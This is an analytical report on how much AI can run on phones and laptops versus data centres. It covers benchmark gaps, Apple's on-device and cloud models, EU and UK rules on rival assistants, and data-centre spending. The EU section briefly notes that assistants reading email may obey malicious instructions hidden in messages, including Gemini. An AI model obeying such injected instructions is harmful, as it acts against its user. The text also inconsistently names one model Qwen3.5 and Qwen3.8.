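The scores support only part of Tunguz's claim. E4B scored 58.6% on GPQA Diamond, above GPT-4o's 49%, but 69.4% on MMLU-Pro, below GPT-4o's 74%. The MMLU-Pro figure for E4B is somewhat doubtful because Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* lists the same 69.4% as a score on a multilingual test. E2B scored below GPT-4o on both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

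E4B's scores also depended on reasoning at length before answering, whereas GPT-4o answers directly. Google measured E2B at 56 tokens a second on an iPhone 17 Pro. E4B uses about twice as many parameters for each token, so it might generate 28 a second. If it needed 5,000 tokens of reasoning for a science question, the user would wait about three minutes for an answer that GPT-4o would begin at once.

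In independent tests, the phone models scored far below the larger ones. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4* (2026) gave E4B 19 points on its index and E2B 15, compared with 39 for the 31-billion-parameter model. It described E2B as suitable for background tasks, simple use of software tools, and understanding images and sound. Phone models can reasonably be said to have first reached GPT-4o-level scores on some tests in April 2026, but they did not offer everything that people used GPT-4o for.

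### Short questions and long tasks

The gap also depends on the task. In Google DeepMind's own results, small models fall further behind when they have to use tools or work with a long text.

| Test | 31B | 12B | E4B | E2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 85.2% | 77.2% | 69.4% | 60.0% |
| Using tools to complete tasks (τ2-bench) | 76.9% | 69.0% | 42.2% | 24.5% |
| Finding the right passages in a 128,000-token text | 66.4% | 43.4% | 25.4% | 19.1% |

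E4B's score is 81% of the largest model's on exam questions, but 55% on tool use and 38% on the long text. An agent needs both weaker skills because it calls tools repeatedly and has to keep track of the results.

Errors also accumulate over a long task. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it will complete a 50-step task 61% of the time. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete it only 8% of the time. These two models would score almost the same on a test of single questions.

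Good small models can partly overcome this, as Qwen3.5 27B's score on agent tasks shows, but they take a long time. Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.8 27B averaged 28.8 minutes per task in its index, on a server that generated 64 tokens a second. The model takes up 13.5 GB at 4 bits, so a high-end laptop that reads 546 GB from memory each second could generate at most 40 tokens a second. If generating tokens takes up most of the time, the same task would take at least 46 minutes on the laptop and leave it little capacity for anything else until it finished.

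Success on tests does not always lead to use. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote that "no one actually used" DeepSeek's R1, the celebrated open-weight model released in January 2025, for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration. They contrast R1 with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, open-weight models from 2026 that they consider capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Both newer models are made for data centres, so models on personal devices have yet to reach the level the paper describes.

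### Why wider access and a lasting lead can coexist

Local models can keep improving without ever catching up with the strongest models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why with a simple model of training. If a developer invests *i* dollars, hardware price performance, *f_h*, determines how many operations the money buys, and algorithmic efficiency, *f_a*, determines how well the resulting model performs. Performance is therefore *p = f_a(f_h(i))*. Chips and algorithms both improve, so the same investment yields a better model each year.

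This has two consequences. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper to reach. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which helps the largest investors as well as the smallest.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three kinds of developer, each with a constant budget. As efficiency improves, the largest investor reaches a new capability first. Later a medium-sized company can afford it, and eventually an individual can. By then the largest investor has reached a more advanced capability.

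Epoch AI estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Suppose that a leader spends 1,000 times as much on training as a follower, and that performance depends only on spending multiplied by efficiency. If both budgets stay constant, the follower needs almost four years to reach the leader's present level and always remains that far behind, although its models improve every year.

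In practice the leaders' budgets are growing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year. If the leader's training budget grew that fast and the follower's stayed constant, the lag would lengthen by about five months every year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of using a model that reaches a given test score had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but that much of the progress at the frontier had required more expensive models.

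The strongest models' lead shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further improvement hardly matters and smaller developers can catch up. Many everyday requests may be similar. The blogger Saagar Pateder wrote in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* that Anthropic's Fable 5 was not much better than earlier models at answering his questions about cooking and cars. For tasks like these, the model on a phone can be two years behind the strongest models without the phone's owner noticing. In competitive work, such as trading or a court case, even a small lead over an opponent can be worth a lot, so better models may never stop being more useful.

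The theory needs some adjustment for personal devices because their owners do not train models. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that when a developer publishes a model's parameters, other people can use it without paying for the training. This helps explain why the lags above are only months or a couple of years, even though phone owners spend nothing on training. The device's memory limits them instead, and a similar logic applies to it. Better compression lets a phone run a model that used to need a laptop, but it also lets a data centre fit a more capable model into its much larger memory.

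Short lags therefore depend on large developers continuing to publish their work. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes Qwen3.8 27B as a "distilled" descendant of Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter model, meaning that its developers trained it to imitate the larger one. According to the article, the published version of the large model lacks some capabilities that Alibaba offers through its own service. If more developers hold back their best work, small models may fall further behind.

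### Forecasts for today's frontier models

Tunguz expects phones to run today's frontier models before people next replace their phones. He bases this on a "450x compression" in 23 months, from 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4o to 4 billion for E4B. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, and Epoch AI lists 1.8 trillion as the size of the older GPT-4. E4B has 8 billion parameters in total, though it uses only 4.5 billion for most of its calculations. Using the total, the compression is 225-fold even from Tunguz's starting figure.

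His forecast holds only if the model size required for a given ability keeps halving about every two and a half months. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' measurements suggest that halving takes about a year. Much of the apparent compression since GPT-4 may come from comparing an inefficient early model with a carefully optimised recent one.

Pateder's forecast is more cautious. In June 2026 he predicted that models equal to Anthropic's Mythos, then among the world's strongest, would be widespread by 2029, and he considered when one would fit on an ordinary laptop. He assumed that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months and that developers will keep fitting more ability into the same memory. He calls the estimate conservative because it assumes no improvement in laptops. But memory has become more expensive, so a $1,000 laptop might have less of it in a few years. His dates are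 for equal test scores, and he expects equal performance in real work to take another 6 to 12 months.

At a conference in 2026, Ahmad Osman forecast that one RTX 5090 gaming card would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027 (AI Engineer, 2026). Because the card's memory is fixed, a model of about 40 billion parameters would have to match one of 753 billion. By August 2026, Qwen3.8 27B was already within a point of GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index. Either small models are improving much faster than Osman expected, or the index leaves out much of what makes GLM-5.2 useful. The second explanation is hard to rule out, given the warning about tuning models to tests.

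Yuchen Jin, in a post shared by ℏεsam (2026), forecast that a gaming PC would run a model equal to Fable 5 at a decent speed by the end of 2027. Jin pointed out that a PC with an RTX 5090 could already run DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, at about 24 tokens a second. That model takes up 142 GB at 4 bits, so at least 110 GB must go in the PC's ordinary memory. This adds about $1,650 to the cost of the PC at the average price of about $15 a gigabyte. Jin's forecast therefore assumes that buyers will pay for far more memory than most computers have.

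More aggressive quantisation can reduce the memory a model needs, but only up to a point. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that the best model for a 128 GB MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index between May 2024 and May 2026, although the laptop's memory had not grown. The 47-point model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fits in 128 GB only because a programmer stored many of its parameters at about 2 bits each. Parameters stored at 1 or 2 bits can hardly shrink further, so developers must then get the same work from fewer parameters.

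## What phone makers have shipped, and who controls it

Few people will ever compress a model and install it on a phone themselves. Most will use whatever the manufacturer has built in, so shipped products are the best evidence of where everyday AI runs. On 8 June 2026 Apple introduced Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant due for release with that autumn's software, and published an unusually detailed account of the models behind it.

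### Apple's five models

According to Apple, two of the five models run on the device and three run on servers.

| Model | Where it runs | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | The device | Text tasks and understanding images |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Apple's most capable devices | Natural-sounding voices and dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple's own chips | General requests that go beyond the device |
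| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple's own chips | Creating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google's data centres | Agents' use of tools, and complex reasoning |

This division roughly matches what we would expect from the tests of local models. The phone handles speech and short text tasks, while agents and difficult reasoning run in a data centre. Apple calls AFM 3 Cloud its server-side "workhorse", which suggests servers also answer many ordinary requests.

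Apple's graders compared text answers from the new models with answers from the 2025 versions. They preferred AFM 3 Core, the phone model with 3 billion parameters, on 45.6% of prompts and its predecessor on 23.3%. For AFM 3 Cloud, the server model, the figures were 64.7% and 8.7%. Excluding ties, the new phone model won 66% of its comparisons and the new server model won 88%, so the server model seems to have improved more in a year. The graders work for Apple, however. They also compared each model only with its predecessor, so the results don't show how far the phone model trails the server model.

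At launch, Apple published only speech results for AFM 3 Core Advanced. Listeners gave its voices 4.15 on a five-point scale and the existing voices 3.87. Graders preferred its dictation to the old system's by 44.7% to 17.6%. iPhones could already read text aloud and take dictation, so these improvements probably take little work away from data centres.

### How a 20-billion-parameter model fits on a phone

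AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters, too many to keep in a phone's memory alongside other apps. Apple's solution is to keep the full model in flash storage, where a phone also keeps photos and apps, and to load only the part that suits the request:

1. Apple divides the model into shared parameters, which every request uses, and groups of parameters called experts, which only some requests need.
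2. When a prompt arrives, a small separate network reads it and selects a set of experts.
3. The phone copies those experts from flash into memory. Together with the shared parameters, they form an ordinary dense model with 1 to 4 billion parameters.
4. This smaller model writes the answer. If the answer is long, the selecting network chooses again from time to time, and the phone swaps in different experts.

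Apple sets the number of active parameters in advance for each kind of task. The new voices and dictation use 1 billion.

A standard mixture-of-experts model chooses its experts afresh for every token, so they must all be in memory already, because flash is too slow to load them from each time. Suppose that a phone reads 3 GB a second from flash and 60 GB a second from memory, and that 4 billion parameters are active at 4 bits each. If half of them are experts that need replacing, the phone must copy 1 GB from flash, which takes a third of a second. If it did this for every token, it would produce fewer than 3 tokens a second, and a 250-token answer would take about a minute and a half. If it did this only once, at the start, the same answer would take less than 9 seconds. These speeds are illustrative, and a standard model would often reuse some experts from one token to the next, but the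 difference would still be large.

Apple's method is less flexible than a standard mixture-of-experts model, which can use different experts for each word. Apple's model has to use the same experts, selected based on the prompt, for a whole stretch of text. The method saves only memory, so the phone generates text no faster than it would with an ordinary model the size of the active part.

### Private Cloud Compute

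Requests that are too hard for the phone go to Private Cloud Compute, a server system that Apple introduced in 2024. An ordinary AI provider is able to read what its customers send, even if it promises not to. Apple promises that nobody can read these requests, including its own staff. In Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company's engineers name five requirements, which amount to the following:

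- Stateless computation: the server uses a request only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards.
- Enforceable guarantees: the system's design enforces the privacy rules, so they do not depend on staff obeying a policy.
- No privileged runtime access: no engineer has a special way into a running server, even to repair a fault.
- Non-targetability: an attacker cannot single out one person's requests without attacking the whole system.
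- Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can check which software the servers run.

The phone enforces much of Apple's privacy promise. It encrypts each request and releases it only to a server that can prove cryptographically that it is running Apple-approved software. Apple publishes this software for inspection and pays researchers who find flaws. To break its promise, Apple would have to approve and publish software that broke it, or exploit a flaw that researchers had missed. This is much better protection than a privacy policy, though it depends on researchers continuing to look for flaws. The same protection also prevents Apple from reading requests to detect misuse.

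Until June 2026 the system ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs in Google's data centres, on chips that NVIDIA identifies as its Blackwell generation. Apple does not own these machines, so it keeps a tamper-evident record of all the Google hardware in the system. For the parts that an attacker could use to steal data, it also requires proof from at least two independent suppliers that the software is genuine. Another safeguard, according to Google Cloud, is a Google chip called Titan that helps ensure each machine starts up with the right software. Apple phased in the protections over the summer of 2026, so the first requests sent to Google's data centres did not have all of them.

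In this arrangement, Google houses the hardware while Apple controls the software that runs on it. Christoffel (2026) reported in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* that Apple had added a message notifying users about features that use Google's servers.

Apple has stronger reasons than most companies to keep AI on the phone, since it sells phones and advertises privacy. Yet it has begun to use Nvidia chips in Google's data centres for its hardest work. InfoQ (2026) described this as an expansion, because Apple's own servers still run alongside Google's. The best-documented on-device system has therefore so far added to the demand for data-centre chips.

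### Google's and Microsoft's built-in models

On Android phones, Google's built-in model is Gemini Nano. A system service called AICore runs it on the device for jobs such as summarising text, proofreading and recognising speech. Google's Gemini assistant also uses much larger models on Google's servers, so Google splits the work between phone and server much as Apple does.

In May 2024 Microsoft announced Copilot+ PCs, a label for computers with at least 16 GB of memory and a neural processing unit that can perform 40 trillion operations a second. On these machines, Windows includes small models such as Phi Silica, which has about 3.3 billion parameters and can rewrite or summarise text without a server. Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, however, was a cloud service and hardly needed the AI hardware that buyers of these PCs had paid for.

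### Where the new agents run

The agents that attracted users in 2026 came from companies that do not make a phone operating system. On 2 December, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user has connected, without waiting for an instruction each time. Mark Zuckerberg said more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, as CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported.

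Both agents almost certainly run mostly in data centres. An agent that acts on its own initiative has to keep working when its owner's phone is locked, out of signal or switched off. It also needs a model that can reliably complete long tasks, which phone-sized models are worst at. OpenAI keeps the parameters of its strongest models private, so Dots can use those models only on servers that OpenAI chooses. The phone mainly displays messages and approval requests, which is close to Thompson's description of a thin client.

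Apple's account of its models does not include a count of requests answered on the device, which would test all this directly. InfoQ noted that Apple and Google had also not disclosed how much server capacity their agreement covers, so outsiders cannot use that figure to estimate the count. Even a published share of requests answered on the device would not show how much computation had left data centres, because one long agent task can use more computation than many simple requests.

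### What the operating-system maker decides

An app developer who wants AI on the device can either use the built-in model or supply another. Most will use the built-in one because, as *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* points out, few apps can expect people to download several billion parameters. Five apps that each brought a 2 GB model would fill 10 GB of storage, and a phone could keep only one or two of the models in memory at once. If all five use the built-in model, the phone needs only one copy. Sharing a model uses hardware more efficiently on a phone, as it does in a data centre, and it gives power to whoever supplies the model.

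Apple sets the terms on which apps can use its models. Any app can call the on-device model through Apple's Foundation Models framework, a set of developer tools. But Apple restricts access to the model on its Private Cloud Compute servers to apps with fewer than 2 million first-time downloads, according to *What's new in AI & machine learning*. A small developer can build a product around the server model, but has to plan for losing access if downloads reach that limit.

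When Apple replaces the built-in model in a software update, every app that relies on it gets the new one, and prompts that worked well with the old model may work badly. Apple reduces this problem by giving developers a tool for testing their prompts, but Apple decides when the model changes.

Apple also controls which requests to Siri and other Apple features stay on the phone and which go to a server. Developers have more freedom inside their own apps, where the framework lets them switch between models during a conversation.

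The operating-system maker can also decide which phones get a model. Memory limits which phones can run one, but Apple also profits when a feature requires a new phone. In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a working paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Scott Morton (2026) argues that Apple has long favoured powerful hardware that it can sell at a high price, and that processing personal data locally helps to justify that price. Makers of cheaper phones have the opposite incentive, because cloud services let them offer similar features on weaker hardware. If she is right, how much AI runs on phones will depend partly on which kind of phone maker does better.

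Scott Morton, an economist, is mainly concerned with what an assistant needs from the operating system. The user has to be able to call it easily. It has to know what the user is doing, act in other apps, and have enough of the phone's resources to run. When she wrote, in July 2026, Google kept many of these abilities for Gemini on Android:

- Holding down the home button opened Google's own tools and showed them what was on the screen.
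- The low-power chip that listens for "Hey Google" did not listen for a rival's name.
- Only one assistant at a time could search the data that apps stored on the phone, because Google tied this ability to being the default assistant.
- Only Gemini could use the channels through which an assistant operates other apps.

Most people carry one phone, so a rival whose assistant works badly on that phone has no other good way to reach them. Scott Morton compares this with search, where Google secured its position by paying Apple, other phone makers and browser companies tens of billions of dollars a year to be the default. Rivals then lacked the queries they needed to improve. She expects AI assistants to learn from use in a similar way, so an early lead could become permanent.

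The comparison has a weakness, which she partly acknowledges. AI already has several strong competitors, and people who want ChatGPT can install it quickly. But her argument also covers tasks such as moving a meeting in the user's calendar, which a rival may be unable to do even if it writes excellent answers.

### Apple's dependence on Google

Apple controls what runs on the iPhone, but it relies partly on Google to make its models. The two companies announced a multi-year agreement in January 2026, and Apple then distilled its five models from Google's Gemini models. Apple trained them on TPUs, which are Google-designed AI chips, and runs the strongest of them in Google's data centres.

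MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) quoted Craig Federighi, who leads Apple's software engineering, as denying that Apple uses any of Google's assistant. His statement is compatible with distillation, because a distilled model has its own parameters, runs without any connection to Google and can have different rules about what it refuses to do.

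Apple depends on the agreement more for future models than for those already on people's phones, which would presumably keep working if it ended. To build the next generation, Apple would need another teacher model or a frontier model of its own. It would also have to move AFM 3 Cloud Pro to other servers.

The agreement also means the built-in models on both iPhones and Android phones derive from Gemini. Their common origin limits the variety of models that Ahn hoped personal devices would bring, though differences in training may keep the two companies' models from making all the same mistakes. Scott Morton argues that the European Commission should investigate whether the partnership reduces competition, since Apple would otherwise be one of the few companies able to challenge Google on phones.

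### What the EU has required of Google

The EU's Digital Markets Act places special duties on the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free access to the operating-system features that its own services use. On 16 July 2026 the Commission applied this rule to AI for the first time, in a binding decision about Android. The Commission says about 60% of mobile users in the EU use Android.

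The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features that Google must open. For five of them, Google may first require a rival to obtain a certificate showing that it meets privacy and security standards.

| What an assistant needs | Features Google must open | Can Google require a certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| To be called | Home-button press; wake word | No |
| To understand the situation | Data that apps store on the phone; context for suggestions | Yes |
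| To see and hear | Live input from the camera, microphone and screen | No |
| To act | Tasks inside other apps; operating apps through the screen; phone settings | Yes |
| To run | Google's built-in models; rivals' own models; running in the background | No |

Two of these features concern on-device models. Google must let other companies' apps use Gemini Nano with the same performance as Google's own services. Outside developers could already use the model, so the change mainly guarantees them equal treatment. Google must also let rivals install their own models, run them under the same conditions as Google's, and share them with other apps. This second requirement matters more for control, because apps could then share a rival's model, which would weaken the advantage that the built-in model gets from needing only one copy on the phone.

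Google has until 1 August 2027 to comply in most cases, and until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their wake words at the same time. Phone makers can still choose the default assistant and charge for that position, so the decision does not prevent payments like those Google made for search. It also does not require phones to have more memory or better chips, so a rival's model will have to fit in whatever memory the phone has left.

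Google objects that giving outside apps deep access to Android would bypass safety measures in the hardware (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the risk is real. An assistant that reads email and operates other apps may obey malicious instructions hidden in a message. Google's own assistant, Gemini, can be fooled in the same way, which is a reason to test every assistant.

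The certificates are the Commission's response to this risk, but lawyers disagree with their design. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) argues that the five restricted features are the ones that matter most to a rival, and that Google, or a body that Google approves, will decide who gets them. Some of the conditions are vague. For example, an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which nobody can check with a simple test. Google may also suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm to users. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission ruled that a gatekeeper could not choose which companies benefit from Article 6(7).

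The same commentary compares the final text with the April 2026 draft. The draft set deadlines in early 2027 for many features and would have required Google to publish regular progress reports. The final version allows more time and makes most of the reports public only if the Commission asks. It also replaces several requirements for particular software interfaces with requirements to achieve an equivalent result, which outsiders will find harder to verify. For rivals' on-device models, the final text excludes functions that Android reserves for its own internal components.

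These objections have merit, though the Commission did limit Google's discretion. Google must publish its proposed conditions by 1 February 2027, consult other companies about them, and decide each application within four weeks. It may not add commercial conditions. Under these rules, control over which model runs on a phone is separate from control over what the model can do. A company could put its own model on every Android phone without a certificate, but its assistant would need one to search the owner's stored app data or order a taxi in another app.

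A second decision on the same day may matter as much for small models. Phone models answer few factual questions correctly, so they need a search engine. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) says that Google must share anonymised search data with competitors, including AI chatbots with a search function, from January 2027 at a price set by a formula. Another company's assistant could then combine a local model with a search service not owned by Google, if somebody builds a good one.

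### The dispute over Siri AI in Europe

Apple has refused to bring Siri AI to iPhones and iPads in the EU under these rules. Apple argued in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that the Commission's interpretation would force it to give any AI system almost unlimited access to a user's device. It had proposed a "Trusted System Agent", an intermediary through which other assistants could use the same features as Siri. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI at once and introduce the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

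The Commission denies blocking anything. Its spokesperson, quoted by Euronews (2026), called the decision "Apple's and Apple's only" and said Apple had asked for an exemption instead of finding a way to comply. A Commission official, Wezembeek, told MLex that Apple had effectively wanted a "regulatory holiday".

Both accounts can be true, because the law does not ban Siri AI but attaches a condition that Apple considers unsafe. The proposed 18 months would have given Siri a long head start in a market where, on Scott Morton's argument, early users are especially valuable. If security were the only concern, Apple could have delayed Siri AI until the intermediary was ready and launched both together. However, building a safe intermediary is hard, and the Commission's later decision about Android gave Google more than a year and allowed it to screen applicants.

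*EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a call between Apple's Tim Cook and the Commission's Henna Virkkunen on 30 June. By 18 August, Apple still had no date for launching Siri AI on iPhones in Europe, according to *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026). Apple did plan to offer it on Macs in the EU, because the Commission has not designated the Mac's operating system under its gatekeeper rules. Europeans may therefore get Apple's newest assistant on their laptops well before their phones because of regulation, rather than memory or battery life.

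According to its *EU Citizens Q&A*, the European Commission is also investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers, partly because AI services depend on them. Moving work from the cloud to the phone would replace one set of powerful companies with another, and Microsoft belongs to both because it has Windows and a large cloud business.

### The UK's slower approach

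The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Apple's and Google's mobile platforms "strategic market status" on 22 October 2025, for five years. This status allows the CMA to impose rules on the two companies, but it has not yet imposed any on AI. In its plans for the companies, the CMA had said it would explore what AI services such as voice assistants need to compete on phones (CMA, 2025).

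Unlike in the EU, rival assistants in the UK have no general right to the features that Siri uses. The closest the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has come to granting one is a set of commitments that Apple offered in February 2026 and finalised in April. They set up a process through which developers, including makers of rival assistants, can ask for access to features of Apple's operating systems. The CMA has said that it will consider formal requirements if the process does not work.

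By early December 2026 the CMA's formal proposals for Apple concerned the chip for contactless payments and the freedom of apps to send customers elsewhere to pay. On AI, it promised only to monitor developments and consider action if concerns emerged. Waiting lets the CMA see what happens in the EU, but people may have settled on an assistant by the time it acts.

### The case that gatekeepers are losing their grip

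Apple's own tools provide some of the best evidence against the gatekeeper argument. Apple's framework now works with cloud models such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and with models from any other provider that follows a common set of technical rules. A developer can write an app once and change the model later, which makes it harder for any provider to raise prices or lower quality. Another Apple tool, Core AI, lets an app run a model of the developer's choice on the device, with no server and no charge per token.

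The fear that the operating-system maker will control AI seems exaggerated for PCs and Macs. Their owners can install almost any software and give it access to almost any file. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot withdraw it or change what it refuses to do. Apple even maintains an open-source tool, MLX, that people can use to retrain language models on one Mac or several connected ones.

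It is better founded for phones, because developers can change models mostly just inside their own apps. The developer of a writing app can replace Apple's model with Claude in an afternoon, but cannot make Claude answer when the user says "Siri", or let it read and reply to the user's messages. Open weights do not help, because the operating system restricts this access whichever model the developer uses. The restriction may even matter more as models improve, because a better model could do more with that access.

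Dots and Muse avoid this obstacle by working through the user's online accounts. An agent on OpenAI's servers can read a connected mailbox or order from a shop without needing access to the phone from Apple or Google. But it needs the cooperation of whoever runs the accounts, which for many people's email is Google. Still, Muse's rapid growth shows that a company without a phone operating system can reach millions of people quickly.

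This reverses the link Srinivas drew between local AI and ownership. An agent that runs on a phone needs the phone maker to allow it memory, background time and permission to use other apps, so it depends more on the phone maker than an agent in a data centre does. Unless rules like the EU's work well, companies competing with Apple's and Google's assistants have a strong reason to keep their agents in data centres.

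## What spending and demand data say about data-centre investment

The companies that build the most data centres are increasing their investment, and are not planning for phones to take over the work. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure, meaning long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. That was 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their full-year forecasts total $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January.

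| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth in a year | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | 118% | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | 114% | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | About 30% | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | 80% | $135–145 billion |

Microsoft's quarterly figure comes from Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, and its growth rate is a rough estimate from Fitzgerald's total. Some of the money has nothing to do with AI, since Amazon's total includes its warehouses as well as $51.1 billion for its cloud division. Amazon and Google both expect to spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars between them.

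Customers are still buying cloud services. Chittum reported that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year and that revenue at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew by 48%. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October, but it blamed late deliveries of capacity from other firms.

This spending is getting harder to fund. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. That fits a June projection in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* that capital expenditure by these four companies and Oracle would exceed their cash from operations at about this time.

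They have also signed contracts for years ahead, which are harder to cut than next year's budget if demand disappoints. At the end of September, Google had commitments to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies, plus $152 billion in other obligations and leases that had not yet started. Together these are more than five times its capital expenditure for 2026. Anthropic, which mostly rents its computing, has spending commitments of $900.9 billion, according to Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026). The two totals probably overlap, because Google rents capacity to Anthropic and has to buy equipment to provide it.

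### Who owns the computing power, and what the world's phones add up to

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a standard data-centre chip. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024. Ownership therefore became more concentrated while people were predicting the opposite.

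Phones are the obvious place to look for computing power outside data centres, since billions of people own one. Suppose that 4 billion phones are in use, each with 6 GB of memory that it can read at 60 GB a second. Suppose also that each calculates as fast as the iPhone 16 Pro did when processing prompts in tests by Tummalapalli and colleagues, which works out at about 1.8 trillion operations a second. These assumptions are generous for older phones. The table compares these phones with the 48,000 racks of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, using specifications from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). The racks made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power, so the last column multiplies their figures by 2.5 to estimate the world total.

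| Measure | 4 billion phones | 48,000 Nvidia racks | All AI chips (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, in millions of terabytes | 24 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Reading speed, in millions of terabytes a second | 240 | 28 | 69 |
| Calculation, in millions of petaflops | 7 | 42 | 105 |

A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. In theory, the phones have 12 times as much memory as all the AI chips and can read it more than three times as fast. They calculate much more slowly, but the comparison understates their relative speed because the racks' figure is the manufacturer's maximum at 4-bit precision, while the phones' figure comes from a real test.

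But phones cannot work together as one big computer. Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model from China, takes up about 500 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so it would need 167 phones at 3 GB each. For each token, every phone in the chain would do its part of the calculation and send the result to the next. With a delay of 50 milliseconds per transfer over a mobile network, one token would take more than 8 seconds and a 1,000-token answer more than two hours. The 72 chips in a rack, by contrast, exchange results over short, fast cables. The chain would also break whenever a phone lost its signal, and owners would have to use their own battery power and mobile data to process strangers' messages.

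On-device AI avoids these problems because each phone runs its own small model, but each phone serves only its owner. If people use the model for ten minutes a day, the phones together use an average of 1.7 million terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, about a fortieth of what the AI chips can provide. Batching widens the gap because it lets a chip serve many users each time it reads the model from memory.

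### A simple model of displaced demand

The effect on data centres depends on two shares. One is the share of AI computing that goes on inference, since training will stay where it is. The other is the share of inference computing used by the requests that move to personal devices. Multiplying them gives the share of AI computing displaced:

*displaced share = inference share × share of inference computing that moves*

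If inference takes 60% of data centres' AI computing and the requests that move to devices use 20% of that inference, data centres lose 12% of their AI work. If those requests use 80%, data centres lose 48%.

Growth can make up for the loss. If demand multiplies by *g* each year and a share *D* of it disappears, the time needed to return to the old level, in years, is

*t = −ln(1 − D) / ln(g)*

The four companies' spending is growing by 84% a year. If demand grows at the same rate, its annual growth factor, *g*, is 1.84. A 12% loss would then set demand back by about two and a half months, and a 48% loss by about thirteen months.

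| Growth in demand per year | Delay if 12% moves | Delay if 48% moves |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 months | 43 months |
| 84% | 2.5 months | 13 months |
| 150% | 1.7 months | 9 months |

The last row uses the growth rate of the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, which has been about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But sales and spending measure what companies are building and don't show whether customers will want it. If demand grew by only 20% a year, as in a more mature industry, data centres would take more than three and a half years to make up the larger shift. If demand stopped growing, as mainframe sales did after 1976, they would never make it up.

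The formula also treats the shift as sudden, but people replace their phones over several years. If 48% of the work moved at a steady pace over five years, annual growth in the remaining work would fall from 84% to 61%. An investor could easily mistake that for an ordinary slowdown.

### Replacing the assumptions with measured shares

OpenAI's computing in 2025 was about half inference and half research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, research and training had taken more than half. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) described training as the main use of AI computing and expected inference to dominate by the end of the decade, whereas Deloitte put inference at two-thirds in 2026. These estimates may cover different things. A total for all AI computing includes the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements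 for social networks, and there is little reason to move these to phones because they learn from everyone's behaviour. OpenAI's inference share of about 50% is the better guide for AI assistants.

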